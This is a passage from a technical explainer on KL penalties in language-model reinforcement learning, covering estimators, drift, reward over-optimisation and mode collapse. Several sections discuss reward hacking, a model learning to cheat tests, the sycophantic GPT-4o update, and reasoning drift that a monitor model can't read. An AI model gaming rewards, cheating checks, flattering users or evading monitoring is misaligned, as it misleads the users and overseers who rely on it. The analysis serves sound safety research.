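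*EMA Policy Gradient* adds a third estimator, k2, which is half the squared log-ratio. Its average is wrong (0.285 in the example, where the true value is 0.368), but using it in the loss gives the correct gradient for each token.

### Four placements compared

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with rewards from a verifier. They sampled five completions per prompt, always from the current model, and tried values of β from 0.05 to 1. The table shows their results alongside each version's average push on the log-odds of "tea" in the 0.9 and 0.1 example, at β = 1. A negative push moves the model back towards its starting point.

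| Estimator and placement | Push on "tea" | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.198 (correct) | Stable, best scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the loss | −0.400 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | +0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

The last row has the wrong sign. "Coffee" has a large k3 because the model now writes it less often than it used to, and subtracting k3 from the reward lowers the reward when the model does write it. "Coffee" then becomes rarer and its k3 grows, so the penalty drives the model away from the reference. In the experiments, putting k3 in the reward failed at every β, in both models.

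With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. The stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as we would expect if the penalty did not pull the model toward its starting point.

k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss, the other stable placement. For Qwen at β = 0.05, it scored 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training hadn't covered. For Llama, the relative gain was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than elsewhere (3.7%). A smaller β gave higher scores in both placements.

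GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which is stable but changes the target. If the four completions A to D were single tokens, the optimum under the resulting penalty, β × KL(π0 ‖ πθ), would be β × π0/(λ − r), with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, D gets 33%, compared with 4% under the tilted distribution, because this opposite divergence adds only a small penalty for making a rare completion common but a large one for abandoning a common completion. A developer who runs GRPO with this penalty and an unnormalised reward is therefore not aiming at the tilted distribution, even though the code estimates the right KL divergence.

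### Penalties inside GRPO

An early token in a completion affects which text follows, and so how far the later tokens are from the reference model. A penalty in the loss leaves out this effect because it includes only each token's own log-ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the correct gradient, each token's penalty is the sum of its own log-ratio and all the later ones.

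Putting k1 in the reward would include those later terms, but it causes a problem if GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight completions in a group pass. Without a penalty, every advantage is zero. Once the penalty is subtracted, the rewards differ only because of it, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels β. A β of one millionth then moves the model as much as a β of 1. Yao and colleagues observed training collapse with this placement. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, whose main experiments used a baseline without the division, but their advice doesn't apply unchanged to standard GRPO.

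As a remedy, Yao and colleagues propose computing the advantage from the verifier's reward alone and subtracting the summed log-ratios afterwards. In their main test with a large model, on mathematics, this raised pass@16 and left the model with more entropy and less drift than penalties in the loss did.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a different repair, multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. When the two models are the same, the ratio is 1 but its gradient isn't zero, so differentiating the product yields both terms of the formula above. In the tea example, −0.400 and +0.202 add up to the correct −0.198. DeepSeek made this change for stability, because uncorrected k3 puts very large weight on tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero under the current model. The corrected version still works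 token by token, so it leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

### The reference model and the sampling policy

People often say "the KL" without specifying which of two distances they mean. The KL penalty measures distance from the frozen reference model, while clipping and several related devices measure distance from the policy that generated the current batch, which may be only a few updates old.

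Clipping limits change relative to the model at the start of each batch, so small steps add up. In the four-completion example, ten replicator steps of size 0.1 each move the distribution by about 0.0014 nats, and together they move it 0.15 nats from the start, roughly a hundred times as far as a single step.

Developers limit how far the model moves from the sampling policy mostly to keep the update valid when they take several steps on one batch. The probabilities can also differ because the software that generates text often computes them slightly differently from the software that trains the model. DeepSeek-V3.2's training discards a failed completion if the current model has moved too far from the policy that sampled it, measured by the average log-ratio over the completion's tokens. It keeps successful completions no matter how far the model has moved. DeepSeek reports that this steadied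 some otherwise unstable runs.

A KL penalty can also keep the model close to the sampling policy. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a penalty, with β = 0.04, in small experiments that train from scratch and so have no reference model. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end and was rarely earned.

The two kinds of restraint can substitute for each other to some extent. Shah and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on samples from versions of the model that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with a penalty towards the reference (β = 0.005), in either of the two good placements, stayed stable. Large training runs generate text and update the model in parallel, so their samples can lag in the same way. This is a strong practical reason to keep a reference model,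 and it has little to do with Bayesian inference or preserving the prior.

### From an adaptive β to none

Jaques and colleagues used KL control in 2017 to stop reinforcement learning from ruining what a sequence model had learned from data. In some of their 2019 experiments on language models, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. After each batch, the software computed the relative error (measured KL − target)/target, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. β therefore rose when the divergence was above the target and fell when it was below, by at most 2% per batch. A target in nats is easier to interpret than a value of β, but the theory doesn't determine what the target should be.

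InstructGPT in 2022 penalised divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model. According to Lambert, the objective also included the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text as a second restraint, because RLHF had made the model worse at standard language benchmarks.

DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04 for GRPO and put the penalty in the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept this form but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy, since a model trained for thousands of steps may need to move a long way. With these resets, the penalty mainly limits how far the model moves between resets, not how far it moves in total. If training reached the tilted optimum before each reset, the exponents would add, so four rounds at β = 1 would end at the target for β = 0.25.

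In March 2025, Yu and colleagues, who introduced DAPO, and Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, advocated dropping the penalty for drifting from the starting model when training models to produce long chains of thought. Liu and colleagues argued that the penalty had mainly guarded against a reward model becoming unreliable on unfamiliar text, which isn't a problem when a program checks the answers. Without the penalty, training also doesn't need the reference model, which saves memory and computation.

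A fixed β penalizes long completions heavily for slight changes spread over thousands of tokens. If each token has drifted by 0.01 nats on average, a completion of 1,000 tokens is 10 nats from the reference, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.4. At 10,000 tokens the penalty is 4, more than the whole reward for a correct answer. Learning to pass doesn't in itself require this much drift. Going from a 1% pass rate to nearly 100% takes at least 4.6 nats, and the penalty for that minimum is only 0.18. But a real network changes many things at once when it learns, so it can drift further than the minimum.

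### Practice in 2026

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still penalize the tuned model's KL distance from a reference model. Some RLVR implementations use this penalty and others omit it, for various reasons.

DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the KL penalty in December 2025 but set its strength by domain, and its developers found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the GRPO settings for its specialist models as close to those of earlier work, which suggests but does not confirm a similar use of the penalty. The final V4 model is distilled from more than ten specialist teachers by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences from the student to each teacher, so the teachers replace the starting model as the reference. DeepSeek computes each divergence by summing over the whole vocabulary at every position, because estimates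 from single sampled tokens made the gradient too noisy. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) kept the standard sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and its developers attribute essentially all of the gains to better data and environments.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 used the sampling policy as its anchor. Its 2025 objective included a log-ratio to the policy that had produced the samples.

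Smaller projects often leave the penalty out. *TACLer* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing it frees the model to improve without making training unstable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because two H100 processors couldn't hold both the policy and the reference model. The absence of a penalty is therefore weak evidence that a project's developers thought it harmful.

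### Does training without a penalty stay close anyway?

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so it mostly strengthens things the model already does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this keeps the model near its starting point even without a penalty for moving away, and that reinforcement learning damages old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does because the model stays close.

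Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used either GRPO, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term, or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. They then gave the language models six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Scores on these tests hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell after supervised fine-tuning, most sharply for the models trained on mathematics.

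To look for the cause, the researchers built a task small enough to train on to full convergence. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture. Many solutions were therefore equally accurate, though some were much further from the starting network than others. Forgetting, measured on pictures of clothing, closely followed KL(π0 ‖ πθ) on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for KL in the reverse direction and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved.

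The 0.96 that Lambert quotes is for the digit task, and the figure for the language models was 0.71. The result is still useful because a developer can measure this divergence without any data from the old tasks.

Two further tests suggest that the training distribution matters more than the algorithm. In the first, supervised training on the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which never pushes an answer down directly, behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method with negative examples behaved like supervised fine-tuning. REINFORCE and GRPO both sample from the current model, so the result counts against the idea that learning from mistakes protects old skills.

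Under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward provably converges to the passing distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, among those the network can represent. If the network can represent any distribution, the result is the filtered model. The proof treats training as a series of projections, in which each step filters the current distribution and then fits the model to the filtered one.

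The plain softmax gradient favours a solution near the starting model, but it misses the nearest one and loses variety during training. Suppose a verifier fails A and passes B, C and D. Under the plain gradient equations, B has about 95% of the probability when the pass rate reaches 99%. The divergence from the starting model is then 1.02, while the minimum for that pass rate is 0.86. With unlimited training, the model would always write B, which is much closer to the start than always writing D but further away than the filtered model.

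### When old behaviour is part of the target

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study forgetting in a model that mixes two behaviours, an old one with weight w and a new one with weight 1 − w. If the two never produce the same output, supervised training on new examples alone has a loss of log(1/(1 − w)) plus a term that doesn't depend on w. The first term is 0.69 at w = 0.5, 0.11 at w = 0.1 and zero at w = 0. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model had already learned it perfectly, because any weight on it raises the loss.

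One analysis of reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL divergence from the model to a target that contains the old behaviour with weight α. The loss is lowest when w, the model's weight on the old behaviour, equals α, so the old behaviour survives. When the two behaviours overlap, learning the new one slightly disturbs the old one. For bell-shaped distributions, this disturbance shrinks exponentially as the distributions move apart.

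In this account, the direction of the divergence matters less than one might expect. Supervised fine-tuning forgets more than training with reverse KL, despite reverse KL's reputation for dropping parts of a distribution, because the supervised target omits the old behaviour. With reverse KL, the old behaviour survives only because the target includes it, so the result doesn't extend to training without a penalty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the old behaviour can also vanish in TTT-Discover, a recent method that favours the highest rewards, if its KL anchor is too weak. Their model has no prompts, whereas a real language model usually receives different prompts for old and new tasks. Whether it forgets the old tasks depends on the parameters they share with the new ones.

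### Drift in the language of reasoning

*RL's Razor* concerns tasks that a small model could learn without moving very far from its starting point. By contrast, Sullivan and Koller's theorems in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) allow unlimited drift under RLVR and imply that limiting drift also limits reward. How worrying this is depends on what the theorems count as drift.

Sullivan and Koller define drift as KL(P ‖ πθ), where P is the unknown distribution of human language for the same prompts. The theorem on RLVR covers every sequence of models whose average reward never falls. Drift grows without limit in some of those sequences, but the theorem doesn't imply that gradient descent will produce them.

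The theorem about reward relies on the fact that a perfect score requires the model to put all its probability on one answer, which makes KL(P ‖ πθ) infinite if people sometimes give other answers. But the divergence grows very slowly as the model approaches a perfect score. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people are right half the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a divergence of 2.76 nats in its answers, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has 3.91. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 1.15 nats, and the divergence can increase this way without any strange words in the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, human-sounding reasoning would mostly lead to wrong answers, so a correct answer after such reasoning means the words have changed their meaning. That may be true for the hardest problems. They acknowledge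 that the theorem doesn't show how steep the trade-off is, and their experiments don't test it.

A KL penalty limits this drift at the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution can be at most 1/β nats further from human language than the starting model was. That is 25 nats per completion at β = 0.04, but 1,000 at β = 0.001, which barely limits the drift. The tilted distribution also leaves the relative odds of correct completions unchanged, so each wording would be as common among correct solutions as it was in the starting model. Strange wording that the starting model almost never used in correct solutions must therefore come from a missing penalty or from training that did not reach the tilted distribution.

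Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on school word problems, using three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds for each method. They cut each chain of thought at ten points and had three other small models predict the final answer from the text before each cut. Reasoning counted as legible if these models could predict the answer early. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR produced less legible reasoning than supervised fine-tuning, even between checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

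Qwen was also the only one of the three that could already do much of the task. If a correct answer anywhere in its output counts, it started at about 61% and reached 79% with RLVR, and a good part of that improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama went from about 8% to 23%, and Gemma from 3% to 12%. A plausible way to reconcile the results with *RL's Razor* is that a model stays close to its starting point when it can already do the task and drifts when it has to find something new. But with only three small models and one dataset, any other difference between Qwen and the rest could explain the pattern. The comparison also favours supervised fine-tuning, which trained on tidy human solutions to the same kind of problem.

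Copies of Llama and Gemma trained in separate RLVR runs were also worse at interpreting one another's reasoning than separately fine-tuned copies were, which suggests that the RLVR copies drifted in different directions. A developer who uses one copy to monitor the reasoning of another trained on the same data may find that the monitor can't interpret it.

DeepSeek has used a separate reward to limit one form of this drift, the mixing of languages. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and adding a reward for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but somewhat reduced performance. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used a language-consistency reward alongside its KL penalty. The KL penalty treats a useful new step in a proof the same as a stray Chinese phrase if both were equally unlikely under the reference model, whereas a separate reward can penalise only the phrase.

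## Does staying close protect against a flawed reward?

Developers often justify the KL penalty as a guard against the reward model's mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument that a model maximising only the learned reward may exploit errors in it. Staying close to the reference model should help because the reward model is likely to be most accurate on text like its training data, and the reference model mostly writes such text.

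### How the target magnifies an error

Write the reward as r = v + e, where v is a completion's true value and e is the reward model's error. The tilted distribution becomes

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(v(y)/β) exp(e(y)/β) / Z

An overrated completion gets an undeserved factor of exp(e/β), which for an error of 1 reaches about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Suppose D's reward of 2 in the four-completion example is a mistake, and D is really worth 0, like A.

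| β | Probability of D | Measured reward | True value | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.49 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 4.59 |

The true value peaks at a β of about 0.49, when the model has largely stopped writing A and hasn't yet switched to D. A penalty of that strength protects the developer, but the developer can't identify it from the measured reward, which rises all the way down the table.

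The covariance rule for traits explains the downturn. As 1/β increases, the average true value v changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the measured reward, which is the variance of v plus the covariance of v and the error e. If v and e are independent under the starting model, they remain independent under every tilt, because the tilt multiplies probabilities by one exponential factor for v and another for e. The average true value then never falls as 1/β increases. It equals what an error-free reward would give at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL divergence from the starting model. A downturn therefore requires errors that favour the worse completions.

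### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of completions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

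They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which software draws n completions from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model at all. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

PPO: gold score = d (a − b log d)

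The constants a and b differ between methods, and b shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The PPO curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

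Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably change the gold score at that distance. The penalty also made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. This fits the equivalence between early stopping and a penalty under the replicator equation. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

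PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The set-up treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out the mistakes that human raters make about what they want.

### How far can the data take you?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution, they proved that

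gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further cannot raise the upper bound.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M went from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score reached with the smallest proxy tracked √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment supports very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) grows by about 40%. They selected from or reweighted a fixed pool of samples and didn't train a policy, so how well the law carries over to PPO is an open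 question.

Other recent work suggests that the form of the penalty matters more than Gao and colleagues found. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares periodically resetting the reference model with keeping it fixed and dividing β by the round number. If every round converged, both methods would have the same targets. Dividing β by the round number led to higher gold reward than a fixed β, but resetting led to the highest of the three. The proposed explanation is that resets keep the model near the region, found in the previous round, where the reward model works well.

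The downturn also appears when performance is measured by correct answers rather than by another reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied best-of-n with a learned reward model to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) go further in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, but their theorem is too strong. It states that for any bounded true reward, under both best-of-n and tilting, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This fails for tilting if the example includes a fifth completion, E, with a starting probability of one in a million, a measured reward of 3 and a true reward of 1. As β falls, the average true reward climbs to 0.72, drops to 0.11 near β = 0.16, and rises again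 to 0.69 at β = 0.1. HedgeTune, their method for finding the best stopping point, needs some samples with known true rewards and could settle on the wrong peak in a case like this.

### Best-of-n and the tilted distribution

Researchers like best-of-n as a comparison because its KL has a simple formula. Give each completion a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting model's outputs that it beats. The starting model's ranks are spread evenly, and the best of n has density n u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

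KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

The derivation assumes that no completion is likely enough to be sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can move it at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. In the four-completion example, best-of-16 is 1.06 nats from the starting model. The formula is close when n² times the probability of the most likely completion is far below 1, which is plausible for an essay but not for a yes-or-no answer.

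The best-of-n density n u^(n−1) is itself a tilted distribution, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). This fits a result by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, that best-of-n is essentially the RLHF optimum for a monotone transformation of the reward.

The match is looser for the untransformed reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the two distributions converge for long outputs if each token is independent of the others and the reward adds up over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extended the result in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of earlier text. In their theorem, the divergence per token vanishes, but the total can still be large. They also showed that,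 for a single draw with no ties, the match is exact only if the rewards follow an exponential distribution below some maximum. Assuming evenly spread rewards, Khalaf and colleagues got within 0.007 nats of the optimum by drawing n from a Poisson distribution.

The remaining difference matters when the reward has errors. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it can never make a completion more than n times as likely as before, however badly the reward model overrates it. Best-of-16 gives the overrated D a probability of 15%, while the tilted distribution with the same measured reward gives it 23%. The tilted distribution also has a lower true value, 0.69 compared with 0.85 for best-of-16.

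### What a rare fault costs

Suppose one completion in a million contains some fault that the reward model mistakes for excellence. If training raises its share from q to s and leaves everything else in proportion, the divergence is

KL = s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

KL divergence is an average over outputs, so a drastic change in one output in a hundred adds little to it. Raising the frequency of a fault from one in a million outputs to 1% adds only 0.08 nats, while raising it to 50% adds 6.2. By comparison, a model that starts with a 40% pass rate has to move at least 0.92 nats to pass every time. Any KL limit loose enough for ordinary learning therefore also allows a fault to become ten thousand times more common, and even a 1% rate is high if the fault is deleting a user's files.

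How often the target distribution produces the fault depends on how much the reward model overrates it. If all other completions score about the same, the tilted distribution gives the fault a probability of 1% when the error is 9.2β and 50% when it is 13.8β. At β = 0.04 those errors are 0.37 and 0.55, so a small increase in the error can turn an occasional fault into one that appears in half of the outputs. Best-of-1,000 would cap the same fault at 0.1%.

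A pass-or-fail verifier can be wrong by at most 1, but staying close to the original model may not protect against even that error. Suppose the original model cheats the tests in about one in a million completions. If it also solves the problem honestly 10% of the time, cheating stays at about one in 100,000 of the passing completions, because honest and cheating passes get the same reward. If it can't solve the problem at all, the target at β = 0.04 is to cheat nearly every time.

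### When the errors have a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about this weakness. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as you like. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

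The proof moves a small share of probability, c/t, onto completions that score above t. This raises the average reward by at least about c, while the KL divergence from the original model is roughly c/t times the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the original model's chance of scoring above t. The table gives the results for c = 10 with a heavy tail (p = 1/t³) and a light one (p = e^−t).

| Threshold t | Share moved | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
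|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 in measured reward requires about 10 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy wherever the threshold is, but with the heavy tail the required divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises. If the true value is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the start must have nearly the same true value as before, despite the enormous measured gain. The heavy tail also makes Z, the average of exp(r/β), infinite at every β, so there is no tilted distribution to aim at.

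The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily find them. In the table's first row, these completions turn up once in a billion samples. Rewards for texts of limited length are also, strictly speaking, bounded, so the practical risk depends on whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores, which are light-tailed, to 16,000 completions from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the original model by 13 nats and the average reward by 0.03. These results are somewhat reassuring about those reward models, but 16,000 samples would miss a one-in-a-million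 fault 98% of the time, and the search covered a minute fraction of possible strings.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to guarantee protection either. Kwa and colleagues also proved that with light-tailed errors, and no upper limit on true value, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. But the proof assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which they doubt is the case in practice. They give an example in which the reward model is accurate on very good and very bad answers but noisy on middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Selecting for extreme scores then mostly picks middling answers that the reward model overrates. They put the limiting true value at 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling band, but selection still can't raise the true value past that. Dependence of this kind is their best explanation for the downturn that Gao and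 colleagues saw, given that open reward models look light-tailed.

### Changing the restraint or the reward

Huang and colleagues replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π0 over the tuned model's outputs, minus 1. It penalises rare faults far more heavily than KL does. Raising the probability of a fault from one in a million to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100, while raising the pass rate from 40% to 100% gives only 1.5. The average error can't rise by more than the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the error's variance under the starting model. This bound rules out the catastrophe in the table, since the heavy-tailed distribution there has a finite variance. In their GSM8K experiment, a sampling method based on this divergence didn't lose accuracy as n grew.

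However, chi-squared penalizes a rare completion just as heavily when its score is accurate. Huang and colleagues prove that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. When good answers are rare under the starting model, no method that uses only the flawed reward can reliably tell them from errors.

Another option is to sharpen the starting model before tilting it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* does this by raising π0 to a power α. With α = 2 and β = 0.25, the overrated D falls from 58% to 5%, and the true value rises from 0.41 to 0.89. But C, a good answer, also becomes much rarer relative to B. The method sets its exponents using a small set of samples with known true rewards. It can also pool several reward models, although shared mistakes limit the benefit. In one of the paper's worked cases, if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling ten models helps less than pooling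 two independent ones.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues against relying on distance at all, because a model that stays close to its starting point is still maximising the wrong reward, only within a smaller region. It recommends correcting the reward instead. One way to do that is to collect fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this would raise the final gold score by b d log k if the constants in the PPO curve stayed the same after each update of the reward model.

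### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

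On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can make the total reward favor flattery. Suppose flattery lowers a reply's score on the primary signal by 0.3 and raises its score on user ratings by 0.5. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05. At a weight of 0.7, flattery raises the total by 0.05. With β = 0.05, this change in weight moves the target odds of flattery from 0.37 times the starting odds to 2.7 times.

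OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The users' ratings probably reflected what they liked at the time, so this error was a gap between what people approve of and what is good for them, which a gold reward model can't reveal.

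OpenAI's account is good evidence that the mix of rewards was at fault, though the company calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new signal. It also didn't publish the weights or training curves, so outsiders can't tell whether the sycophancy appeared at the start of training or only late in it, as would be expected from over-optimisation.

OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether it used a penalty, how strong it was, or which reference model it measured from. There is some reason to doubt that a stronger penalty would have helped, because flattery isn't rare. If 10% of the starting model's replies were flattering, raising that to 50% would take only 0.51 nats of KL divergence, less than many useful changes require.

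## Why do tuned models lose variety?

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model repeat a few of the many acceptable completions it could give, which researchers call mode collapse. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. When they sampled 16 proofs of one theorem from the trained model, all 16 were identical.

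We wouldn't expect this from the tilted distribution, because with a pass-or-fail reward it preserves the starting odds among passing completions. If A fails and the others pass in the four-completion example, the filtered model (the starting model conditioned on passing) stops writing A, and entropy falls from 0.93 nats to 0.64. But every passing completion becomes more common, and D rises from 1% to 2.5%. A model that matched the tilted distribution would never make a correct answer rarer on a prompt it had trained on. Yet after GRPO, the Lean model failed on some held-out theorems that the starting model had proved in the same number of attempts.

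### A narrow target

One explanation is that the target itself has little variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfect training would often produce a model that puts most of its probability on a few outputs. Suppose there are only two possible completions, which start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, the target makes the higher-reward completion exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

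Reversing the direction of the penalty gives a less extreme target, and GRPO in effect does this by putting k3 in the loss. In the same case, the better completion is still about 200 times as likely as the other, which gives it 99.5% of the probability.

A larger β helps only up to a point. Two completions are equally likely under the usual target when

β = (difference in reward) / (log of their starting odds)

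A β of 1/ln 30, or about 0.29, balances B and D at their original rewards of 1 and 2. Another pair of good answers will usually need a different β, so no single value balances them all.

This explanation works well for reward models, which rarely give two poems exactly the same score, but less well for verifiers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two answers earned the same reward, and one began and ended training 15 times as likely as the other. They count that as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, but the imbalance came from the starting model, not from training. Kruszewski and colleagues ran their main GRPO baseline without a KL penalty, so that run had no tilted target.

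### A target the network cannot match

Another explanation is that penalised training minimises a divergence called reverse KL. Suppose a model can only produce a single bell curve and the target has two separate peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because reverse KL heavily penalises probability in the gap between them. Researchers call this mode-seeking. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks and the gap, which they call mode-covering. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to mode-seeking, as do Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Mode Collapse*.

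But the contrast depends on the model being too simple to match the target. When GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a model that had a separate probability for every outcome, minimising either divergence recovered both peaks. So reverse KL alone can't explain the loss of variety. The network must also be unable to match the target, or training must stop before it does.

Dymetman gives an example with five completions, of which the first three pass. Suppose the network can't produce the filtered model, and the best it can do is one of two candidates:

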